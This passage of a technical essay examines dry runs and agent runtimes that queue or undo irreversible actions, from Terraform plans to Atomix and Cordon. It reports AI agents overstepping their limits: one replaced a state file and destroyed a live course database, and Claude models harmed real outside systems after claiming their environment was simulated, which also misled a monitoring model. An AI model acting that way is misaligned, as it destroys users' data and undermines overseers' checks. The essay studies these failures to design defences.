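Amazon's reply concerns who was at fault and doesn't address the report that the agent chose to delete the environment. Both accounts can be true. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and a plan that built the replacement first might have made it harmless. Employees told the newspaper that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so a colleague has a chance to notice a plan that starts with a deletion.

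In March 2026, after further outages on Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon replied that none of the incidents had involved code written by AI and only one had involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineering team's mistake affect more than it should have.

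## When can a dry run be trusted?

A dry run is meant to find faults before they reach users, unlike a canary release, which finds them by exposing a few real users to them. A dry run also helps with the kind of review Amazon now requires, because a colleague can read a list of the effects instead of guessing them from the code.

A dry run is a reliable guide to the real run if:

- it uses the same code as the real run;
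- it starts from the same state;
- it has no effects of its own outside the rehearsal;
- the real run then does exactly what the rehearsal did.

### Five kinds of dry run

The table starts with the kind closest to the real thing.

| Kind | What actually runs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A run on a copy of the data | The real program, including its writes | Real users, full load and any change since someone made the copy |
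| A request that the real server checks but doesn't store | The server's own checks | Everything that storing the request would set in motion |
| A computed list of changes | A comparison between what exists and what someone wants | The changes themselves |
| An emulated system | A stand-in that imitates the real one | Whatever its builders didn't know or didn't imitate |
| A language model's prediction | Only the model | The system |

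Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and removes cloud servers, databases and networks to match a written description. Its "plan" command compares the description with a state file, which records what Terraform has already created, and computes a list of what it would add, change or destroy. In an exercise from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, an engineer changes a secret key that feeds into a randomly generated name. The plan lists one item to add and one to destroy, because Terraform can't edit the name and has to delete and recreate it. This is harmless for a name, but if a database had a setting that Terraform couldn't edit, the list would show the engineer that a small edit was about to delete the data.

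A dry run's list of changes can include some that the real run doesn't make. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* describes a plan that listed two changes when the real run made only one. Terraform couldn't read one value until the run, so it had marked everything that depended on that value as a possible change. An extra entry like this wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't hide any change the run will make.

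Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, shows why a dry run should use the same code as the real run. Its older dry run never contacted the server. According to Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), it therefore missed any check that only the server makes, and it couldn't show the default values that the server fills in or the changes that plug-ins make to a request. The developers added a server-side version. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the server handles a dry-run request like any other, and so returns an error if the object already exists, but it doesn't save the result.

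Many faults appear only after the save. *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide from the Kubernetes-based project Knative, notes that the dry run starts no programs and contacts no outside systems. If an engineer misspells the name of the program to install, the request could pass the dry run, then fail when Kubernetes looks for the program.

Plug-ins can also cause hidden effects, such as writing to their own databases even when the server saves nothing. Kubernetes therefore rejects a dry run unless every plug-in involved has declared that it supports dry runs. Prisma's planning command, which emptied a live database in July 2026, had no comparable safeguard.

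### The wrong starting state at DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The owner, alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The owner was moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, advised keeping it separate from the course platform, but the owner added it to the platform's existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

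The owner had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. The owner let the agent run the plan and apply it, noticed a long list of new resources that should already have existed, and stopped the run. By then Terraform had created some duplicates. The dry run had started from the wrong state, but anyone who read the resulting list could have spotted the error.

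The agent began deleting the duplicates, and the owner copied the old state file across so that the agent could tell which resources were new. Without the owner noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed to finish the job with "terraform destroy", as a "cleaner and simpler" method. That command deletes every resource listed in the state file, which now described the live course platform. The agent's command deleted the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a backup that the owner couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

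Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for someone to type "yes". According to the owner's timeline, this command ran with automatic approval. The list would have been accurate, since the old state file described what existed, and would have included the live database. The owner still believed that only the duplicates would be destroyed, and the agent's explanation was based on the same assumption.

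The owner has since moved the state file to shared storage, so it no longer depends on one laptop. The owner also personally reads every plan and runs every destructive command.

### Plans that expire

Even an accurate plan can go out of date while somebody reviews it. Terraform lets engineers save a plan to a file and later apply only the changes in it. A reply in *Question on "Error*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains how Terraform checks that the plan is still current. Each version of the state file has a serial number, which rises with every new version, and a "lineage", an identifier shared by all versions in the same series. The saved plan contains both, and Terraform applies it only if both match the latest state file.

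Suppose an engineer saves a plan at serial number 41, and a colleague then adds a server, which raises the number to 42. Terraform will refuse the saved plan, so the engineer has to make a new one and have it reviewed again. If colleagues make four changes at random times in an eight-hour day, a plan that spends *t* hours in review is still valid with probability

e^(−0.5t).

That is 37 per cent after two hours and 88 per cent after 15 minutes. A team with slow reviews will therefore see many refusals and may be tempted to skip the saved plan. Splitting the systems among several state files reduces the problem, because a change to one file leaves plans for the others valid.

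A plan also goes stale as soon as Terraform starts applying it. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user whose run had failed partway could no longer even view the saved plan. Finishing such a run requires a new plan that starts from the half-changed state.

The check doesn't detect changes made outside Terraform. The serial number rises only when Terraform updates its own state file, so a saved plan will still pass if someone deletes a server through the cloud provider's website. The check also doesn't detect a state file that was wrong to begin with. If the DataTalks.Club agent had saved a destroy plan after swapping the files, the serial numbers would have matched. Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for approval, so somebody has to inspect it first.

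### Previews that attackers can change

Security engineers call the interval between checking something and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. During that interval, a colleague may change the state by accident, or an attacker may change it deliberately.

People who hold the cryptocurrency ether use a wallet, a program that signs their transactions. Many transactions call a contract, a program stored on the blockchain, and nobody can reverse a transaction once the network has executed it. Many wallets therefore preview a transaction by running it against the blockchain's current state and showing how the user's balance would change.

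*Transaction Simulation Spoofing*, a report by the security company Scam Sniffer, describes a theft that exploited the delay between a dry run and the real transaction. A fraudulent website offered a small payment through a "Claim" button. The victim's wallet correctly predicted that the transaction would add a tiny amount of ether. The attackers then changed the state of their contract, and about 30 seconds later the victim signed. The same transaction then emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000.

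The preview used the right code and state for the moment it ran. Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh the preview before important operations and display its age. *TxT* (2023), a design for testing Ethereum transactions, has the user verify, after seeing the result, that no other transaction has changed the contracts in the meantime. Both measures shorten the gap between preview and execution, but an attacker can still act after the last check and before the network executes the transaction.

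Phantom, a wallet company, closes the gap on another network, Solana, by putting the check inside the transaction. Its wallet adds instructions that compare the actual outcome with the preview as the transaction executes, and the whole transaction fails if they differ. Some of these failures are false alarms. Phantom warns developers that a transaction that would otherwise have succeeded may now fail if, for example, a currency exchange yields a slightly different balance than predicted.

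The shop can use the same method when it deletes its old customer table. Suppose the agent compares the old and new records on Monday and the owner approves the deletion on Wednesday. The deletion command could lock the tables against changes and repeat the comparison instead of relying on Monday's result, then delete the old table only if every record still matches.

### Rehearsing on a copy

An agent can carry out the whole task, including the deletion, on a copy of the data, and people can then inspect the result. GitHub tested its migration tool this way. Full copies are slow to make and take up as much space as the original. This matters little for an annual migration but a great deal for an agent that needs a copy for every attempt.

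A copy-on-write copy, often called a branch, initially shares all its data with the original, so creating it takes seconds. The system stores a block of data separately only when the branch or the original changes it. If a rehearsal rewrites 2 per cent of a 500-gigabyte database, the branch needs about 10 gigabytes of extra storage, while a full copy needs 500. Neon, a database hosting company, offers such branches, and the file systems ZFS and Btrfs take snapshots of files in a similar way.

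The shop's agent could use branches to try three methods of converting the addresses, count how many towns in each result appear on a list of real towns, and discard the two worse attempts. On the live table, every failed attempt would need cleaning up.

Even without branches, a small organisation can afford a fresh copy of its database every day. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, alexeyondata set up a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a query to check that it works. The build takes 20 to 30 minutes. The program then stops the copy, so that it costs only storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. The program was meant to prove that the backups work, but the copies could also be used for rehearsals if day-old data is recent enough.

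A successful rehearsal on a copy doesn't settle how to change the live system. If the shop switches to the converted branch, it loses any address changes customers have made since the agent created the branch. If it merges the branch into the live data, it has to resolve conflicts like those Waghmare and Sufi found when two writers edited the same file. The safest method is usually to run the conversion again on the live table.

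A migration script does the same thing each time, but a language model agent asked to repeat a task may choose different commands, so its rehearsal is weak evidence of what the real run will do. The shop should have the agent write a script, rehearse that script on the branch, and then run the identical file on the live data without asking the agent to decide anything.

A dry run on a copy can also have outside effects. A copy of the shop's database includes its queue of emails, with the customers' real addresses. If a mail program connects to the copy, the dry run may email 40,000 customers. Before the agent starts, someone has to cut the copy off from outside networks and remove any passwords that work on live systems.

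### Asking a model what would happen

When a system can't be copied, such as another company's website, a language model can still predict how it would respond. Ruan and colleagues tried this in 2024 with ToolEmu, which *POLAR* lists among earlier safeguards for agents. A language model received each tool call and wrote a plausible reply, so the researchers could test an agent with bank accounts or door locks that didn't exist. They ran 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, and another model judged whether the agent had done something dangerous. The safest agent failed in about 24 per cent of cases. Human reviewers judged that about 69 per cent of the failures ToolEmu found were realistic, so nearly a third were questionable. That figure doesn't measure how many dangers the emulation missed.

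ToolEmu used simulation to test agents before anyone used them. WebDreamer, which Gu and colleagues introduced later in 2024, used it during the task. Before each action on a website, the agent listed several options, and a language model described what each would lead to. The agent then took the one that seemed to bring it closest to its goal. This raised the success rate on a set of web tasks from about 18 to about 24 per cent. An agent that actually tried the actions and then went back did slightly better, but that method requires a website that can be reset, and clicking "buy" on a live shop places a real order.

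Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 5 steps of a 5-step task right 77 per cent of the time, and all 20 steps of a 20-step task right only 36 per cent of the time. A prediction is therefore most useful immediately before an irreversible step, when the agent can read the actual state and has only one step to predict.

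*POLAR* (2026) works at that point, but it checks only whether a tool call could be undone, not what its full result would be. For each tool in a given field, a person writes down in advance which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. When an agent proposes a call, the software rebuilds the current state from the database and the record of calls so far, never from the model's own account. It then looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed one. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the lowest score determines the total, so one irreversible step brings it to zero. The software blocks any call that scores below 0.8.

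Kang, Cho and colleagues, who designed *POLAR*, tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and company, with and without the check. With the check, the average score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale of 0 to 1, and the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, including one whose score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

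These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they can't establish whether the blocked calls were dangerous. The losses may have occurred because customers often want something irreversible and the agent fails when a check refuses it, but the experiment didn't test this. The shop's owner, for example, wants the emails sent, and a correct prediction that they can't be recalled doesn't settle whether to send them.

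### Simulations that were real

A supposed dry run is dangerous when its actions can affect real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems. All four happened during security tests built by the same partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at a real company.

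In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents it found to models mistaking real targets for part of the exercise. After a closer study, it withdrew that explanation as too simple. It now says that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and that they were willing to do harm in pursuit of the task.

The clearest evidence that belief in a rehearsal removes caution comes from the third model, an internal one. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real and had wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and in each replay gave the model up to ten further actions in which to stop:

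| What Anthropic added at the start of the model's reasoning | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% |
| A neutral statement | 14% |
| A statement that the company was real | 100% |
| A statement that the internet was simulated | 0% |

The last two rows differed only in the stated belief, so here that belief controlled what the model did. The top row is less reassuring because it suggests that the model's decision to stop in the actual incident was partly luck.

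The evidence on Mythos 5 is mixed, and its talk of a simulation may have been as much an excuse for continuing as a reason. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged signs that the systems were real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed one decision with stronger signs of reality. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from 11 per cent, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. It abandoned the original plan only after an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.

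Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, lowering the share of replays in which the model acted against it from 69 to 67 per cent. A notice that access was forbidden lowered it to 23 per cent. The model dropped its caution because it assumed it had permission, and an agent can assume that just as easily about a live system as about a rehearsal.

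Anthropic also ran each model 150 times in simulated versions of the tests, in which an automated auditor controlled the surroundings. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In each of those runs, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. These figures are hard to apply to real systems, because the models were right about the fakery and the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A model that can recognise a simulation may behave better outside it, which makes it hard to learn from any dry run how careful an agent will be.

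Much of a model's training takes place in simulated environments, and Anthropic suggests that this could lead models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest, such as guessing many passwords, and justified it on the grounds that the environment was fake. Because the environment really was fake, nothing in the episode contradicted this excuse.

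An operator who wants an agent to rehearse should make the rehearsal harmless whatever the agent believes, by cutting off the network and supplying only passwords that don't work elsewhere. The operator can also tell the agent to act as if everything were real, but instructions are weaker protection. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets directly before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90 per cent of replays, compared with 40 per cent when three turns of the model's own work separated the reminder from the action.

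The reviewer of a dry run can be misled in the same way. Anthropic tested a monitor, another language model that reads an agent's work and flags dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was simulated led it to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged about half of the actions.

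## Can the software around an AI agent hold back its irreversible actions?

Unlike a written instruction or a monitor, the runtime carries out every tool call, so it can hold an email in a queue however sure the agent is about sending it. Several research groups have built runtimes that do this, and the queue worked in their tests. A queue works less well when the agent needs to see an effect before continuing, when a task has several final effects, or when someone has mislabelled a tool.

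### A queue between the agent and the world

The designs differ in detail, but the basic procedure is:

1. The runtime intercepts each tool call before it reaches the outside system.
2. It looks up what kind of effect the call has.
3. If it can undo the effect, it runs the call at once and records how to undo it.
4. If nobody can undo the effect, it puts the call in a queue and tells the agent so.
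5. When the agent has finished, the runtime checks the task as a whole. The check may be a program, another model or a person who approves the release.
6. If the task passes, the runtime releases the queue. Otherwise it empties the queue and undoes everything else.

Suppose the shop's agent works customer by customer, which is the worst order for the shop. The runtime would still hold all 40,000 deletions and emails until the end, so the irreversible part would start late even though the agent hadn't planned it that way.

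### A holiday booking in Atomix

Atomix, the runtime that Mohammadi and colleagues built, sorts effects into three main classes. Each tool has an adapter of about 17 lines of code that gives the class of a call and lists the records the call reads or changes.

| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | A hotel reservation | The runtime makes the reservation | The reservation stands | The runtime cancels it |
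| Bufferable | A change to a local file | The runtime stores the change | It applies the change | It discards the change |
| Irreversible | An email | The runtime holds the email | It sends the email | It discards the email |

In one example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a hire car, then writes the customer a confirmation email. The reservations go through at once, so the agent can include the real booking details. The runtime holds the email in a queue and sends the agent an acknowledgement that it is queued.

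Once no call is running, the orchestrator (the program that directs the agents) seals the transaction. After that, no more records can be added to the list of those the transaction has read or changed. Without a seal, the runtime might send the confirmation while the agent still had a booking to make, and that booking might fail. If a new effect appears after the seal, Atomix aborts the transaction.

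Suppose the flight booking fails after the agent has reserved the hotel and then the car. Atomix discards any queued email, cancels the car and then cancels the hotel. The hotel keeps its cancellation fee, which Atomix reports to the operator as something it couldn't undo.

### Waiting for other agents

A sealed transaction may still have to wait, because another agent may be changing the same booking. Atomix numbers the work in order. For each record it also keeps a marker, called a frontier, and the orchestrator may move a record's frontier up to a given number only when all lower-numbered transactions that touch the record have committed or aborted. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

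frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every record r that T has read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 is moving a hotel reservation from Friday to Saturday. Transaction 9 has read the reservation, arranged a taxi for Friday and queued an email about it. The taxi booking's frontier is already at 9, but the hotel's is at 7, so the email waits. When transaction 7 commits, the orchestrator can move the hotel's frontier to 9.

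The email is now out of date, and Atomix detects this with a second check. Atomix gives each record a version number that rises with every committed change. Transaction 9 read version 3 of the reservation, which is now at version 4, so Atomix aborts the transaction, cancels the taxi and lets the agent try again. A transaction on another customer's booking would not have had to wait.

In 100 simulated runs with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes. Locking each record only during a single call allowed about five conflicts per run, because one agent could change a record while another was still planning what to do with it.

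*Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) found similar conflicts when several agents edited one program. In one task, running the parts of a human-written plan in parallel saved about 40 per cent of the time but produced errors. A revised plan that also ordered conflicting reads and writes succeeded, and was still 1.23 times as fast as running the parts one at a time.

### How Atomix performed

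Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on simulated retail customer-service tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes before the tool acted and sometimes after. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes.

| Method | No faults | 10% of calls fail | 30% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|---|
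| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Checkpoint replay saves the state of the work, restores it after a failure and runs the later steps again. At the heaviest fault rate, it completed 16 of 30 tasks and Atomix completed 17, effectively a tie. The other six setups tested included sagas, try-confirm-cancel and an agent with no protection.

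These fault rates are far higher than in a normal service. If 30 per cent of calls fail, only 3 per cent of ten-call tasks run without a fault. The gap also depends on how the faults arrive. When the researchers grouped them into bursts of three, with about 12 per cent of calls failing overall, Atomix completed 20 of 30 tasks and the unprotected agent completed 18. The researchers also built their own versions of the competing methods rather than testing finished products.

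The methods differ more clearly in the email test. In each of 500 trials, an agent tried to send an email, and then a problem such as a failed tool, a timeout or a changed record required the task to abort.

| Method | Emails that got out, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Sagas | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
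| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |

Sagas leaked emails because they send first and compensate later, and a delivered email can't be undone. Checkpoint replay leaked them when it repeated a call after a tool failure or timeout. In another 500 trials where the email should have gone out, every method delivered it every time, so Atomix did not avoid leaks by blocking everything.

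Try-confirm-cancel did as well as Atomix here because the researchers had written special code for the email tool. Try-confirm-cancel needs about 50 lines per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. For 20 tools, Atomix would therefore need roughly 340 lines instead of 1,000, with no difference in safety.

Atomix checks only whether the work is complete and up to date, not whether the email is worth sending. When a transaction's content was wrong, Atomix committed it in all 22 trials, and in none once the researchers added a content check.

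### Checking the whole task

*Cordon* concentrates on that check and gives the example of an agent investigating a fault. The agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, writes a note and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message may reveal the key. A filter that looks for the exact key would miss it if the summary had encoded or reworded it.

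Cordon runs the task in three parts:

- File changes go into a "shadow" copy. The agent's later reads use this copy, so it can build on its own changes while the real files stay as they were.
- Messages and other outside actions go into an "effect outbox", which works like the transactional outbox but covers any kind of outside request.
- For each result, the runtime records which earlier results it came from. The summary has a link to the log, and the message has a link to the summary.

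At the end of the task, Cordon checks the shadow copy, the outbox and the links together. One rule forbids sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised recipient, and another forbids changing a sensitive setting based on untrusted text. If the task passes, Cordon moves the file changes into the real workspace and releases the messages.

The developers tested Cordon on 45 workflows. An agent with no protection completed the forbidden action in all 45. Adapters based on existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 in time. In one case, an ordinary-looking helper command added a line to the settings that control remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted a large number of files.

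The developers built the workflows themselves by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Many of the risks become clear only across several steps, and Cordon was built to track such risks, so a perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Each case also tested only one type of defence, so we can't infer from the 14 how many workflows a system with all nine would have stopped.

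When Cordon intercepted an action, it often requested a person's approval. It did so between 36 and 45 times in timed runs of the same workflows. When every request was approved, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Cordon barely changed the agent's scores on ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks (90 per cent against 87.5 on one, and 100 per cent on the other).

The shadow copy also makes changes easy to undo. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon discarded the changes in about 4 milliseconds, and work could resume every time. Restoring files with Git, the version-control tool, never worked, because it left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

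### Undoing repairs that fail

A shadow copy isn't much help to an agent that repairs a live cloud system, because it has to change the real system to find out whether a repair works. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, let the agent try a repair and undo it if the system ends up worse. They score the system's condition as

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

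where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. STRATUS records the state before a repair, runs at most 20 commands and calculates the score again. If severity is no higher than before, the repair stays. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

Severity may rise during a repair. In one example, moving programs off a faulty machine raises it from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a bad version raises it from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS returns the system to the state where severity was 15.

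This works only if the undo is exact. STRATUS therefore rejects any action it can't reverse or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It also lets only one agent change the system at a time, so that an undo can't erase another agent's work.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems (69.2 per cent) on one benchmark, AIOpsLab, where the next best agent managed 46.2 per cent. On another, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18, and the benchmark's own agent solved 9.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system and repeated the AIOpsLab test:

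| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 69.2% |
| Several attempts, but no undo between them | 23.1% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% |

These numbers (9, 3 and 2, from 13 problems) are small, but the difference is large. Most of the benefit of further attempts disappeared if each one had to start from the mess left by the last. The ITBench result is weaker evidence, because in eight problems STRATUS restarted the failing programs. That happened to remove the artificial fault, but it wouldn't repair a faulty disk or a wrong setting.

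The guarantee that severity never ends up higher also doesn't cover harm done during a repair. Chen and colleagues call the temporary rise in severity "hidden", meaning hidden from the other agents, but customers may still notice it. If the shop's website ran on that system, an undo would restore the old version but not the orders the shop lost while severity was at 30.

### Checks in other places

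*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early runtime for agents, instead lets people verify an action after it has happened. It calls this "post-facto" validation, and combines an undo function with limits on the damage an action can do. People may find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command, but a sent email can't be undone, so it would need the limits.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adds compensation and independent validation to plans that several agents carry out together. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring, acting and checking, and adds only validated results to its workspace. One check compares the model's confidence in a piece of code with and without the evidence it has gathered. If the evidence makes little difference, the code may not be based on it, and the agent looks again.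 Sun and colleagues report a 10.6 per cent improvement over existing agents, but this measures the quality of the analysis, and a wrong chart in a workspace is easy to replace.

*POLAR* refuses a call with a low reversibility score instead of queuing it. A person assigns each compensation a loss between 0 and 1, and the score falls by that proportion. If a hotel's cancellation fee counted as a loss of 0.25, the reservation would score at most 0.75 and fall below the limit of 0.80. Atomix would make the same reservation immediately and cancel it if necessary. A queue can also release a final action the customer wants, such as the confirmation email, whereas after a refusal the agent has to find another way or give up.

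### When the agent needs to see the effect

An agent repairing a cluster of servers changes a setting, looks at what happens and decides what to do next. If the runtime holds the change in a queue, the agent can't see what it does. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, object to methods that store changes until commit for this reason. They add that many live systems, such as a running cluster or another company's service, can't be realistically reproduced in a private copy.

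They let changes take effect immediately but prepare the undo first. Each tool has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever the undo will need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For a command that deletes a database, "prepare" saves a full copy of its structure and contents. If the PocketOS agent could only have deleted a volume through a tool like this, the data would have survived. Saving the copy takes time and storage space, though, and may be impractical for a very large database.

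Lyu and colleagues designed CoAgent mainly to stop parallel agents from spoiling each other's work. When one agent changes something another has already read, the runtime notifies the second agent, which judges whether its plan still holds. In tests with a cheap model, the agent misjudged this about 5 per cent of the time. On ten sets of conflicting tasks, CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents one after another, and its correctness was within 5 per cent of the sequential runs. Agents with no coordination passed 13 per cent of trials.

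CoAgent holds back tools that have no undo, such as those that send mail or make payments, until every agent earlier in a fixed order has committed. It doesn't wait for the agent's own task to finish, so the agent can see the result of a payment and continue, but if its next step fails, the payment can't be undone.

Sometimes an agent can't continue a task without the result of an irreversible action. Suppose a hotel won't accept a booking without the reference number from a non-refundable ticket. If the runtime holds the ticket purchase until the end, the agent can't book the hotel. Someone has to divide the task in two, checking everything possible before the purchase and accepting that the hotel may refuse afterwards. A queue can't remove that risk, but it can force someone to decide whether to accept it before the agent buys the ticket.

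### Queued but not sent

With a queue, the agent may also believe that its actions have taken effect when they haven't. Suppose the shop's agent plans to email 400 customers, read their replies and then email the other 39,600. The runtime holds the first 400 emails until the agent finishes, so no replies can arrive. The agent may wait forever, or it may take the silence to mean that nobody has complained and queue the rest. It may also tell the owner that it has emailed everyone, and the runtime may then abort the task without sending any of the emails.

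The acknowledgement should state clearly that the email has not been sent and that no reply will come until the task commits. Atomix also reports the final outcome to the agent, so a runtime could delay the agent's closing report until that outcome arrives. For the shop, it would be better to make the first 400 emails a separate transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that each transaction cover one phase of the work rather than a whole long task. Their tests measure leaked emails and completed tasks, not how often an agent misinterprets a queued message.

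The opposite mistake occurs after the runtime releases an email. If the mail server's reply gets lost, the agent or the runtime may send the email again. To prevent this, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested software that responds to an unclear result by checking the outside system to see whether the effect has happened. It retries only if the effect is missing, using an idempotency key. If it can't tell, it waits and checks again.

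They tried this on two simulated office tasks, with 25 runs for each setting. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with duplicate effects fell from 72 to 20 per cent on one task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the other. The comparison may overstate how well the method works in practice, because they instructed the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys.

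In a smaller comparison, checking and then never retrying produced duplicates in about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for checking and retrying. An operator emailing 40,000 customers might prefer to leave a few unclear cases for a person to resolve.

### Two final effects

Suppose a task ends with a bank transfer and an email to the recipient. The runtime can hold both until every check has passed, but it must then release one before the other. Neither order is safe, as with the two non-refundable tickets, because the second action may fail after the first has gone through.

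Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and acknowledge that Atomix can't prevent it. Two-phase commit would prevent it only if the bank and the mail server both offered a prepare step. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects succeeded and which failed.

The risk grows with the number of final effects. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance of failing for good, independently of the others, and the runtime stops at the first failure. With two effects, the chance of ending up with some done and some not is

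0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 2 per cent.

With ten it is

0.98 × (1 − 0.98⁹) ≈ 16 per cent.

As in a saga, the effect most likely to fail should go first. For instance, if the mail server might reject an address, the runtime could check the address before making the transfer.

Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services should let an agent's runtime stage, validate and revert changes. This would solve the problem for any service that agreed, but operators would have to support something much like a prepare step, and an agent may take minutes to decide, whereas a database takes milliseconds. Services that already sell reservations with a time limit are the most likely to offer this.

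### Calls that go around the runtime

Atomix can hold back only the calls that pass through its adapters. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to the hosting company. A carefully labelled tool for deleting volumes in the runtime would have made no difference if the agent could send the same request from a general command line.

A command-line tool is hard to label because it can do almost anything. Cordon handles this by running each command in a temporary copy of the workspace and blocking the network by default. If a command needs the network, the request goes through a program that allows only listed addresses. Those measures would probably have stopped the PocketOS request, unless the hosting company's address was on the list. Copying the workspace makes commands slower to start, and the delay grows with its size.

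The operator can also keep passwords and tokens where only the runtime can read them. An agent that gets around the queue then has no authority to delete anything. This is harder than it sounds, because an operator may not know what every token allows, as Crane found.

### Who labels the tools?

The queue also depends on the labels in the adapters. In the email test, putting the email tool in the wrong class let 300 of 500 messages out. Mohammadi and colleagues tried other mistakes too, with 200 trials of each:

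| Mistake in the adapter | Result |
|---|---|
| It lists more records than the call touches | No harm, but agents may wait unnecessarily |
| It lists too few records | 66 conflicting changes |
| It gives the wrong class of effect | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
| It has no compensation | 35 effects leaked, with an alert to the operator |

Only the first mistake is safe, and the others are easy to make. Waghmare and Sufi's review suggests that first guesses tend to overstate how reversible a tool is. The right label can also depend on the details of a call. For example, a tool that updates a customer's record may have no outside effect when it changes most fields, but send an automatic email when it changes the customer's address.

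Writing labels for every tool takes work, and Lyu and colleagues gave some of it to a language model. Their system includes an agent that builds new tools during a task, each with a list of what it touches and, where possible, an undo. On a system that offered only a command line, the agent built 25 tools, and the number of tasks completed rose from 45 to 63 out of 71. The increase suggests that the tools are useful, but it doesn't establish that the undos work, because a task can succeed without anyone running them. An operator could test each undo on a copy of the data before relying on it.

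Treating every unlabelled tool as irreversible keeps unlabelled irreversible actions from running too early, but it also delays harmless ones. If nobody has labelled the tool that looks up a customer's order, the runtime will hold the lookup until the end of the task, and the agent will have to work without the answer. An operator who wants the safe default therefore has to label the harmless tools first.

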